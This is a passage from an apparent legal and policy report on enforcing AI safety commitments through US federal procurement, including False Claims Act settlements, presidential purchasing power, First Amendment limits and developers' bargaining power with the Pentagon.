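| 2025 | Illumina | Sold agencies gene sequencers with insecure software | Lawsuit by a former employee | $9.8 million |
| 2025 | Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant Capital | Failed to meet security requirements in an Air Force contract | The companies reported it themselves | $1.75 million |
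| 2026 | LOGZONE | Failed to meet security requirements in two Navy contracts | Government audit | $507,144 |
| 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace | Failed to meet security requirements in a defence contract | Lawsuit by a former employee | $2.04 million |

The Guidehouse case is the closest parallel to a company skipping an AI test. Guidehouse and another company were helping New York State distribute federal rent aid during the pandemic. They admitted that they had not completed the required security testing before the program's website opened in June 2021. The state shut the site down about twelve hours later, after applicants' personal information appeared online.

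LOGZONE shows how unreliable a company's own assessment can be. It gave itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors then gave it -170, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. In practice, the government may accept less than three times the restitution amount. Honeywell paid about 2.1 times the $972,628 counted as restitution in its *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with the Justice Department.

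The Illumina case is relevant to AI because the alleged weakness was in the product the company sold, while most of the other defence cases concerned systems on which contractors kept government information. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* describes allegations covering sales from 2016 to 2023. The government did not have to show that hackers had broken into any of the machines. By the same logic, a developer could be liable for lying about a model's safeguards even if nobody had used the model to cause harm.

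However, a settlement is weaker evidence than a court ruling. Companies often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and the Justice Department noted that its claims against LOGZONE were only allegations. The Aerojet case came closest to testing the theory. Aerojet argued that the requirements could not have been material, because the government had known about some of its security gaps and kept awarding it contracts. A judge allowed a trial on the claim that Aerojet had obtained contracts by fraud, partly because its disclosures might have been incomplete. Aerojet settled on the second day of the trial.

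### What AI safety terms lack

The settlements depended on the combination of a specific requirement, a written statement that the company met it, and someone able to contradict that statement. For example, when a company tells the Pentagon in writing that it requires a second form of identification at login, a cybersecurity assessor can check the claim, and an engineer who works on the system will probably know if it is untrue.

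Few AI safety terms set a standard clear enough to prove a statement false. GSA's clause calls for "reasonable efforts" on accuracy, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide with no passing score. No agreed method exists for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One developer might spend months testing for this with outside biologists, while another might ask the model fifty questions in an afternoon. Both could truthfully certify that they had tested for biological risks.

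The Act is therefore better suited to simple facts about what a developer did than to judgments about whether a model is safe. A court could decide whether the developer ran a named test, on which version and date, and whether it gave the agency the real results. Gibson Dunn describe a road-building case involving similar facts. In February 2026 two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over allegations that they had skipped required tests for more than a decade and submitted data copied from earlier reports.

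Some AI documents, such as the model cards that OMB tells agencies to request, might already support a case. If a developer invented the test results in its model card, gave the card to an agency and then billed for the model, it could be liable for using a false record to get paid. The agency would have to show that the results mattered to its decision, which would be difficult if it had never read them.

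AI companies have many employees who could contradict a false certificate. The Act lets them sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15 to 25 percent if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. Rachel Tenney, the former Honeywell employee who brought that case, will receive $375,823, according to the Independent Tribune. In the worked example, an employee would receive between $1.08 million and $1.8 million of a $7.2 million recovery if the government took over. An early employee of a leading developer might have shares worth more than that.

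Insiders matter all the more because private lawsuits by outsiders would probably miss this kind of fraud. The Justice Department says "data miners", who search public government data for signs of fraud, have filed more than 45% of private suits since fiscal year 2024. But public spending records would not reveal that a developer had skipped a test.

The precedent also suggests that the process is slow. Seven years passed between NIST's standard and the 2022 settlements, and another three before the Pentagon began phasing in certification. Raytheon settled in 2025 over conduct that the Justice Department alleged had begun in 2015. Section 1513 of the latest defence act could start the same process for AI security, but a penalty imposed ten years later would do little about a model that its developer replaces within months.

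### Declaring a term material in advance

The Trump administration has tried to make materiality easier to prove by having contractors concede it in the contract. In January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14173, which targets diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. It required agencies to include terms in every contract and grant under which the recipient certifies that it runs no DEI programme that violates federal anti-discrimination law, and agrees that complying with that law is material to the government's payment decisions. Law360's *How to Address FCA Risk After 4th Circ. Ruling on DEI Orders* notes that these terms help with two elements of a fraud case, falsity and materiality.

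A federal judge in Maryland blocked the certification requirement in February 2025, but the Fourth Circuit let it take effect again in March and overturned the judge's order on 6 February 2026. The appeals judges reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to run a programme that violates anti-discrimination law, according to JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against DEI Executive Orders*. They considered only whether the executive orders were unconstitutional on their face (Potomac Law, *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction on Anti DEI Executive Orders*). Their ruling therefore allows the government to require the certificate but does not decide whether a false one would be material.

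*Escobar* suggests that the contractor's concession would help the government but not settle whether the term was material, because the Supreme Court held that labelling a term a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive. Fox Rothschild's *FCA 101 Materiality* (2026) raises the same issue about a second order, from March 2026, which has a new contract clause that is also labelled material. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately about materiality in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), and Reed Smith read his opinion as requiring a real link between the broken term and the main purpose of the contract.

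The Justice Department argues that such a link exists because obeying anti-discrimination law is a core condition of receiving federal money. In April 2026, a technology company agreed to pay about $17.1 million in the department's first settlement under its civil rights fraud initiative. The settlement shows that the threat of penalties can lead a company to pay, but no judge had to rule on the department's argument.

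A president could use the same approach for AI safety by ordering agencies to require a testing certificate and a statement that testing is material to payment. The link to the contract's purpose would often be easier to show than for a diversity programme, because the test concerns the product the government is buying. The link would be clearest for a model that controls part of a power grid. If an agency only used a model to summarise emails, the developer could argue that a missing biological weapons test matters as little as the foreign staplers. The statement would be much more convincing if agencies refused to pay when a certificate was missing.

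### The challenge to private lawsuits

Defendants have argued that the Constitution does not allow private people to sue in the government's name. A federal judge in Florida agreed in *Zafirov* in September 2024. She held that the whistleblower was exercising the power of a federal officer without being appointed as one.

The Eleventh Circuit unanimously overturned that decision on 1 September 2026. It held that people who bring these suits are not officers because they do not hold a "continuing" position, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Four other appeals courts had already rejected similar challenges. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026) explains that the judges still sent the case back for the trial court to consider two further arguments: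 that private suits take away executive power that belongs to the president, and that they interfere with the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out.

Three Supreme Court justices have encouraged challenges of this kind, and the Third Circuit heard arguments in March 2026 over a $1.64 billion award in a private suit, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* lists another challenge pending in the Fifth Circuit. For now, an employee who knows a developer lied to an agency about a test can sue.

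If the challengers won, the government could still bring cases itself, as it did against LOGZONE after an audit. But it has no comparable team auditing developers' safety tests, so it would depend on employees to report false certificates even though they would have no right to sue and no guaranteed share of the money.

Private suits do not fully solve the problem of an agency that would rather ignore a violation. The Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss a suit over the whistleblower's objection, and the Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) that judges should nearly always grant the request. An administration that badly needed a developer's model could therefore end the case. But the whistleblower has a right to a court hearing, so ending the case would be harder to hide than continuing to pay the developer despite the violation.

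## How far a purchase contract can legally reach

A purchase contract covers what the government buys, but many safety commitments concern everything a developer does. A company may have publicly promised to protect its model weights from theft or to delay a release until it finishes testing. The government cannot simply copy such promises into a contract for an office chatbot and require every supplier to sign.

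### From the product to the whole company

These example terms run from the product itself to the company's dealings with everyone else:

| Term | What it controls | Connection to the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Test the version sold to the agency before delivery | The product | Direct |
| Tell the agency if that version's safeguards become weaker | The product after delivery | Direct |
| Secure the servers that run the agency's copy | How the company performs the contract | Direct |
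| Protect the model's weights wherever the company keeps them | Company security | Close, if the agency uses the same model |
| Publish a safety framework for all the company's models | Company policy and public statements | Indirect |
| Monitor how staff use unreleased models | Internal conduct | Weak, unless the agency will later buy those models |
| Delay any public release until testers have examined the model | Sales to all other customers | Weak |

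The line between product and company is harder to draw for AI than for most purchases. If the Army buys trucks, it has little reason to care how the manufacturer guards the trucks it sells to farmers. But an AI developer often serves an agency and the public from the same weights. Thieves who copied those weights from the developer's commercial servers would also have the agency's model, and could study it for weaknesses. A test of the agency's version may also reveal a danger that affects everyone. The overlap is smaller when the government gets its own version, as it did with Claude Gov.

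Training is difficult for a contract to cover because it has usually finished before the agency signs. The agency can ask for a truthful account of how the company trained the model, but it can set training rules only for later versions.

Few people other than the developer could challenge a term it willingly accepts, so these limits matter mainly when a president or an agency demands the same term from every supplier and one of them sues. That supplier's chances of winning would vary greatly depending on whether the term required it to test the version sold, publish a safety framework or delay every public release until testing is complete.

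### The president's power over purchasing

Presidents usually rely on the Procurement Act of 1949 to set terms for all contractors. The Act, whose stated purpose is an "economical and efficient" purchasing system, allows them to make policies they consider necessary to carry it out. Orders that cover defence contracts also cite this Act because the main defence purchasing statute has no similar wording, according to The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022).

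The closest precedent for turning a voluntary commitment into a contract term is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). To fight inflation, President Jimmy Carter had set voluntary limits on wage and price increases for the whole economy. He then required companies seeking federal contracts worth more than $5 million to certify that they were following the limits. A company that broke them could lose its contract and its eligibility for future ones. The programme covered about $50 billion of purchases a year.

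Labour unions sued, and the court upheld the programme by six votes to three. The majority found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the limits and economical purchasing. It reasoned that contractors that held down their prices would charge the government less, and that lower inflation would reduce the government's later costs. It also rejected the argument that Carter had made the limits compulsory, because nobody has a right to a government contract. But it warned that the Act was not a "blank check" for the president.

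In 1995, President Bill Clinton barred federal agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. Justice Department lawyers defended his authority by pointing out that every court to consider the question had read the president's power broadly. But the D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996) because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. Federal contractors and their subcontractors employed about 26 million people, and the court considered the order a labour regulation rather than an ordinary purchasing decision.

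The government asked for a rehearing, citing a provision that makes procurement authority "paramount" to other laws. The judges replied that the government had already conceded that a president could not contradict a prohibition in another statute (FindLaw). A contract term imposed by a president must therefore be linked to economical purchasing and compatible with other statutes.

Courts disagreed more sharply about President Joe Biden's 2021 order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit accepted that vaccination might well make contractors more efficient, but held that this was not enough. In the majority's view, the Act's purpose does not itself give the president any power. He can only tell agencies how to use powers they already have, which allow "specific, output-related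 standards" for what an agency buys. The majority considered a health rule for every contractor's workforce "worlds away" from such standards.

Judge Anderson, dissenting in part, thought the order fit "comfortably" within the Act because it aimed at economical contracting, according to Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate*. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also ruled against the mandate. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2023, then vacated its decision because Biden had ended the mandate.

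The disagreement continued over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees. The Tenth Circuit found a sufficient link to economy and efficiency (Jackson Lewis, *Tenth Circuit Upholds Court’s Refusal to Enjoin Federal Contractor Minimum Wage Hike*), but the Ninth Circuit disagreed. Pacific Legal Foundation (2024), which represented opponents of the wage rule, told the Supreme Court that even the government admitted the two rulings conflicted. The justices declined to hear the case in January 2025 (Atkinson, 2025, *Justices Cement Biden’s $15 Federal Contractor Wage Rule for Now*), so a president's power still depends partly on where a contractor sues.

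**Testing the version sold** should satisfy either approach. A test concerns the product's quality, which *Kahn* counted as part of economy and efficiency, and is the kind of output-related standard the Eleventh Circuit allows. A developer could still object that a particular test was unrelated to how the agency used the model. The government could answer that if the developer later discovers a serious danger, it may have to withdraw the model, leaving the agency without a service it relies on.

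Whether a contract can require **publishing a safety framework** is less certain. The government could argue that one public document saves many agencies from each requesting the same information. But a developer could give agencies the document privately, so publication mainly benefits other people. The D.C. Circuit might still accept the term. In 2003 it upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices about workers' union rights, although it saw a "rather obvious case" that the order might raise costs. The Eleventh Circuit would probably want a closer connection between the term and the product.

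**Delaying every public release** would be the hardest term to defend. The government's best argument is that *Kahn* counted savings from lower inflation across the whole economy. If a new model helped criminals break into computer networks, agencies would have to pay to repair their own systems, and testing the model before release could prevent some of that cost. A developer would reply that Carter's wage and price limits directly affected the prices the government paid, whereas keeping a model from other customers does nothing to improve the agency's current model and might delay its next one.

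In the Eleventh Circuit, a president acting alone would probably lose that argument, because its judges expect Congress to give clear authorization before the executive uses a power of great economic and political importance. The outcome in the D.C. Circuit is harder to predict. *Reich* would not be an obvious obstacle, since no federal statute gives developers a general right to choose their release dates.

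The developer's place in the supply chain could also matter. In 1981 the Fourth Circuit refused to let the government impose its contractor rules on a company that insured contractors, because the link to purchasing costs was too weak. A laboratory whose model the government buys through a reseller is much closer to the purchase than an insurer is. But the link would weaken if the government tried to control the laboratory's other models.

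### Conditions on what a company says

The government can refuse someone a contract for many reasons, but it generally cannot make them give up their freedom of speech to get one. Lawyers call this the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. Three Supreme Court cases show how it might apply to safety terms.

Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would make it harder to work with prostitutes. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to two. It held that Congress can decide what its programme pays for, but cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

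*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) supports the government's power to attach conditions to funding. Congress had threatened to withhold funds from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access they gave other employers. The law schools objected to the military's policy on gay people and argued that the condition forced them to support its message. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the condition controlled what the schools did, not what they said. They might have to send emails about recruiters' visits, but they could still criticise the military. The Court added that Congress could have required access directly, so it could also require it as a condition of funding.

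The third case, *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), concerned retaliation. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their work for such criticism, although judges must consider the government's interests as a customer. It did not decide whether this protection covers a bidder with no existing relationship with the government.

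A duty to test the version sold raises little difficulty under these cases because it regulates conduct. A certificate that the test took place is speech, but it states a fact about the product the agency is buying. Terms that depend on judging a model's political neutrality, such as the "unbiased AI" requirements, come closer to the legal limit. The government can still argue that it is choosing which answers to buy, as long as the developer remains free to sell a different version to others.

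A duty to publish a safety framework is more vulnerable, because it makes the company speak to the public about products the government may not be buying. The developer could compare it to the required policy on prostitution and cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The government would reply that a list of tests and safeguards is factual, and that the company could add its own opinions. That reply would be much stronger if the term covered only the model the agency bought, and much weaker if the company had to declare that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, which some developers do not believe.

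Delaying a release looks like conduct rather than speech, particularly when the company is selling access to an online service. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has a stronger argument that the release is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People cannot read weights the way they read source code, so a court might not extend that protection to weights.

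The government also has a precedent for enforcing a promise to delay publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writing to the agency before publishing it, but he released a book about the Vietnam War without doing so. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced the agreement and awarded his profits to the government. The Court relied on Snepp's position of trust and his access to secrets, so its reasoning fits a developer whose model contains classified information much better than one that only sells an agency a chatbot.

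*Umbehr* limits how an agency can enforce any of the three terms. An agency could end a contract because the developer refused to run a test, but not just because the developer's chief executive wrote an article calling the test useless. Judge Lin applied similar reasoning when she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The same problem could arise when agencies end contracts under NSPM-11. Tillipman (2026) writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the memorandum targets companies showing a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its AI policies. If officials counted public criticism as part of that pattern, a contractor would have a good First Amendment case.

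Trump's diversity orders are a current test of company-wide conditions. His March 2026 order makes contractors promise not to engage in "any racially discriminatory DEI activities" (Cooley, *Executive Order Targets Federal Contractors' 'Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities'*). Opponents sued in Maryland, arguing that the order violates free speech and exceeds the president's power under the Procurement Act (Proskauer, *Trump Order Prohibiting Contractors Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities Challenged in Federal Lawsuit*). On 14 October a federal judge declined to block the order (Wiessner 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). The opponents had not shown that the order was likely to violate free speech (Law360, *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*).

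The Fourth Circuit's early ruling on the 2025 certificates helps the government, but it would not settle a dispute over a safety term because it depended on existing anti-discrimination law. Releasing an untested model usually breaks no federal law, so the government would need another justification for a company-wide ban on such releases.

### Ordinary commercial terms and competition

Congress also limits the terms that agencies can add to commercial purchases. Under a 1994 law, agencies should, as far as practicable, use only clauses that implement a law or executive order, or that match customary commercial practice. The law restrains a contracting officer more than a president, because a president can issue an executive order requiring a safety clause, though the order has to satisfy the Procurement Act.

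Without such an order, a contracting officer could most easily justify testing the version sold. Leading developers already test their models before release, but they do not usually promise each customer a full report. Many also publish safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one would be unusual mainly for smaller companies.

No ordinary software customer demands that a supplier test every product before selling it to anyone, but businesses do pay for exclusive or early access. An agency could buy a 30-day head start on a new model and use the time to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks. The developer would still have to delay the public release, but the agency would get something it needs, which would strengthen the argument that the delay makes government purchasing more efficient.

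Competition rules also limit what agencies can require. Agencies must generally seek "full and open competition", and may include restrictive terms "only to the extent necessary" to meet their needs, unless another law authorises more. The Eleventh Circuit noted that every extra requirement excludes bidders that cannot meet it. A company can challenge an excessive requirement, but must normally object before bidding closes. In *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007), the Federal Circuit held that a bidder who sees an obvious defect in the terms and stays silent loses the right to complain later.

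A requirement to test the version sold would probably survive such a challenge if the test matched how the agency planned to use the model. A requirement to publish a framework could exclude a small developer whose product was suitable, so the government would have to explain why a private description of the developer's safety work was not enough.

The delay requirement is awkward in practice because most commercial models are already on the market when an agency buys them. If the agency accepted only developers that had submitted every past model for testing before release, it might exclude nearly every developer. It would have to apply the requirement to future releases instead.

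An agency could give bidders credit for submitting their models for early government testing, rather than excluding those that don't. Tillipman distinguishes between a "floor", which every bidder must meet, and a "discriminator", which improves a bidder's rating. Used as a discriminator, testing might improve a developer's score for security. She warns that such preferences often become requirements later. The agency would have to announce the preference in advance, because the law requires it to choose a winner using only the factors it has published.

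Other transaction agreements are exempt from most of the commercial and competition rules, which gives the Pentagon more room to negotiate company-wide terms, but the First Amendment still applies to them.

### What an act of Congress would change

Congress can give agencies powers that the Procurement Act does not. The Eleventh Circuit listed several examples. The Clean Air Act stops agencies from contracting with companies convicted of certain pollution offences, and section 4713, the statute the Pentagon later used against Anthropic, lets agencies exclude suppliers over supply chain risks. Congress went further in section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even if only in work unrelated to the government.

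Section 889 is a good model for company-wide security terms. Congress could similarly bar agencies from buying from any developer that fails to protect its weights or releases advanced models without testing them. Such a law would override the usual preference for commercial terms. It would also remove the dispute over economy and efficiency, because the government would no longer need to show that a delayed public release saved an agency money.

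Congress could also influence what developers sell to other customers with a contract term about the product alone. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Tillipman explains that vendors found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain separate versions for the government, and other customers began to ask for the same standard. A testing requirement could spread similarly if a developer sold one model to everyone, but it would have less effect if the developer tested a special government version and released a different one to the public.

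Congress would still have to respect the First Amendment. The condition that the Supreme Court struck down in the HIV case was part of an act of Congress. A statute that makes developers publish frameworks would therefore be safest if it required only facts about their tests and safeguards, not their opinions.

Tillipman observes that a contract binds only the parties who signed it. Congress might not need contracts to delay a public release. It has broad power over interstate commerce, so it could require testing from every large developer, including those that sell nothing to the government. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require large developers of advanced AI to report on their work, according to Spencer Fane.

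A statute could also take options away from the president. If Congress required safety reports but deliberately left release dates to developers, a company could cite *Reich* against a president who tried to delay releases through purchasing rules.

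## Bargaining power and the life of contract terms

Even when the law allows the government to ask for a safety term, a developer can refuse to sign. Its answer depends on how much it wants the government's business and how badly the government needs its model. If the developer accepts, later officials can still abandon the term.

### What the contracts are worth to developers

The Pentagon's July 2025 awards had a ceiling of $200 million for each company over two years, which averages $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter. The table compares that sum with the companies' sales. Anthropic's figures come from its IPO prospectus, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's figure comes from an unnamed source in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

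| | Revenue for the quarter | $25 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8% |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | 0.25% |

When Anthropic signed its agreement, the Pentagon could have provided nearly 2% of its revenue. A year later, Anthropic was taking in $200 million, the agreement's two-year ceiling, about every 26 hours. Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Anthropic therefore gave up about three times that ceiling in one quarter to keep its prices competitive.

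By the end of October, Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's were running at about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI was also nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter, so it may want new customers more than Anthropic does. But $100 million would be only 0.2% of its annual sales. The sum matters even less to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024.

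These comparisons are rough. The Pentagon did not have to spend up to the ceiling, but developers also earn money when agencies and military contractors use their models through other companies' products.

Civilian agencies have even less to withhold. If a hundred agencies had accepted both OpenAI's $1 offer and xAI's 42-cent offer, the two companies would have received $142 between them. Developers make such offers to win users and later sales, so an agency's best chance to bargain comes when the discount ends. By then its staff may rely on the product, which also strengthens the developer's position.

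Government money may matter much more to a smaller company. For a start-up with few customers, $100 million a year could pay for much of its research, and a reseller that sells only to agencies can hardly refuse their terms. The government therefore has the most financial power over companies that do not train the leading models.

The price of a contract also limits which safety terms the government can get. An outside evaluation costing $200,000 is a minor expense on a $100 million contract, so a developer might well agree to one. Delaying a release is much more expensive. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic sells about $5.7 billion a month. If waiting 30 days to release a model cost it only 2% of a month's sales, it would lose about $113 million, more than the Pentagon's average annual maximum.

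### Pressure beyond the purchase price

The government can also affect what a developer earns from other customers. The Pentagon is the largest federal buyer of technology, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* notes that the department's requirements can spread beyond military systems. A software company that serves both agencies and private customers would rather build on one model than maintain two versions of its product, so it needs a model the government accepts.

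The design software company Figma, for example, built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. In May 2026 it told investors that the supply chain designation might harm those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). If Figma had switched models to keep its government customers, Anthropic could have lost the income from Figma's private customers as well.

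A developer can also benefit when other companies rely on its model. Microsoft asked the court to pause the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, arguing that technology companies would otherwise have to change their products and contracts immediately, which could "hamper" soldiers.

The dispute also damaged Anthropic's reputation with companies that had no obvious connection to defence. Axios reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said at least 100 customers, including pharmaceutical and financial technology companies, had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

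Investors' opinions matter even more financially. In *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's share sale could value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A 1% fall from the lower valuation would be $15 billion, or 75 times the ceiling on the Pentagon's contract.

Anthropic nevertheless grew quickly during the dispute, with revenue rising from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the designation. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and the San Francisco court blocked the broadest measures from late March onward. Still, this growth is some evidence that a developer with strong demand from private customers can survive a serious conflict with the Pentagon.

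The June export controls put more pressure on Anthropic than the loss of its contracts did, because they led it to switch off its newest models for every customer. Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Using export powers merely to win a contract dispute would invite a lawsuit, but a developer negotiating with the Pentagon knows that other departments have those powers.

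The government can also offer security clearances and classified information, which a developer cannot buy elsewhere. A company needs a clearance to do classified work, and its specialists may need classified information to understand how foreign hackers or weapons programmes operate. Access to that information could persuade a developer to accept a testing duty that it would refuse for the contract price alone. However, a clearance also makes the developer harder to replace. Anthropic's took 18 months to obtain, and a new supplier might face a similar wait.

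### Who can afford to walk away

Each side's bargaining power depends on what it would do if the talks failed. Anthropic could sell Claude to other customers, and it had said publicly that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on its two usage limits. That statement made its refusal more believable, because giving in afterward would have damaged its credibility.

The Pentagon's position was more mixed. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he wrote, "We don't need it," according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. But he gave the Pentagon six months to stop. Tillipman cites press reports that the military kept using Claude in operations in Iran after the designation, and that Claude was generating proposed targets there through the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon could do without new business from Anthropic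 much more easily than it could remove a model from a system already in use.

OpenAI's quick agreement gave the Pentagon another supplier, but OpenAI then had to worry about being replaced itself. Altman told staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that officials would tolerate its safeguards, even if annoyed by them. On this account, a developer's bargaining power depends on having a better model than its rivals, a lead it may not keep for long.

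The effect of a developer walking away from a contract depends on the disputed term. A developer that leaves because it won't drop a usage limit can at least keep its own model out of the forbidden use. But if it leaves to avoid a testing duty, it can go on selling an untested model to everyone else, and the government must then do without the model or buy it on weaker terms.

Several suitable suppliers would improve the government's bargaining position. An agency that could move its work to another model within a few weeks could credibly threaten to leave over a missed test. The Pentagon now has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, although only some of them train leading models. But competition helps the government get whatever it asks for, and in early 2026 the Pentagon was asking for fewer restrictions.

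Employees and consumers have some bargaining power too. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. A boycott by OpenAI's users helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's March amendment on surveillance to this backlash rather than to any formal legal review.

### How long a presidential condition can last

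Equal employment rules show that a contract condition can last for decades and then disappear in days. In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which required federal contractors not to discriminate on grounds such as race and religion, and to take "affirmative action" to ensure equal treatment. Agencies wrote these duties into their contracts. Larger contractors also had to prepare written plans, and the Labor Department could inspect their records. If a company broke the rules, the government could cancel its contracts and bar it from new ones.

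Johnson extended the order to cover sex discrimination in 1967, and Barack Obama added sexual orientation and gender identity in 2014. The rules eventually covered companies employing about a fifth of American workers.

The order also survived a challenge in 1985, when officials in Ronald Reagan's administration drafted changes that would have weakened its hiring goals. Some cabinet members, many members of Congress and the National Association of Manufacturers objected, and Reagan never signed the draft. Many large employers had already built their hiring systems around the rules.

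Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025. He let contractors follow the old rules for another 90 days, but the Labor Department stopped enforcing them within three days. In February, agencies began removing the equal opportunity clause through class deviations, without waiting for formal rulemaking.

Trump's Executive Order 14173, which introduced the certificates on diversity programmes, also revoked Johnson's order. A contractor that had favoured some groups in hiring to meet its old goals now risked a fraud case if it kept doing so and certified that it was obeying the new rules. The government still enforced its policy through a condition in every contract, but it had reversed much of what that condition required.

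Duties set by statute lasted better, but they still depended on officials to enforce them. Congress had separately required contractors to take affirmative action for disabled workers and certain veterans, and Trump could not repeal those laws by executive order. But the Labor Department paused its enforcement of them too, until July 2025.

### How an administration can undo a safety term

The Biden administration's AI purchasing rules lasted a much shorter time. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump told OMB to revise both of its 2024 memos within 60 days. OMB issued the replacements on 3 April, just over a year after M-24-10 and little more than six months after M-24-18. It needed neither a vote in Congress nor a public comment period to do this. However, OMB kept some of the old requirements despite the change of president.

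Replacing a memo does not change contracts that agencies have already signed. An administration that dislikes a safety term in those contracts has several options:

- **Drop it.** The agency leaves the term out of new contracts and lets the old ones expire. Agencies often buy software services one year at a time, so this may not take long.
- **Waive it.** Officials keep the contract but stop enforcing the term, or agree with the developer to remove it.
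- **End the contract.** A termination for convenience removes the safety term along with everything else.
- **Reverse it.** The agency replaces the term with one that requires the opposite, as happened with equal employment.

The rule that both sides must agree to change a commercial contract does little to protect safety terms. A developer can refuse a new testing duty but has little reason to object if the government offers to drop an existing one, so safety terms are easier to remove than to add.

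The Pentagon has already changed what it wants from standard contract language. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that the department's plan for responsible AI called for standard terms on independent testing and performance monitoring. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to write a standard "any lawful use" term for AI.

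Contract terms are easier to weaken or drop when they are secret. OpenAI's critics could object to its February wording on surveillance because the company had published it, and they got a change within days. If the Pentagon and a developer removed an unpublished testing duty, few people would know to object. Reagan's officials could not rely on secrecy, because employers and civil rights groups knew exactly what Johnson's order required. Publication makes a term politically harder to drop, though Trump's revocation of Johnson's order shows that it doesn't guarantee the term will last.

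A short-lived contract term can still be useful. AI developers release new models so often that a two-year testing duty could cover many of them. A short-lived term would be much less useful for work that takes longer, such as building a team of government testers, because the team might lose its access to models after the next election.

### The debate over regulation by contract

Tillipman thinks the United States relies far too much on individual deals to govern military AI. Each deal binds only its parties, so the limits on a model can vary from one contract to the next. The administration is also removing many requirements from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which leaves the parties even more to settle in each deal.

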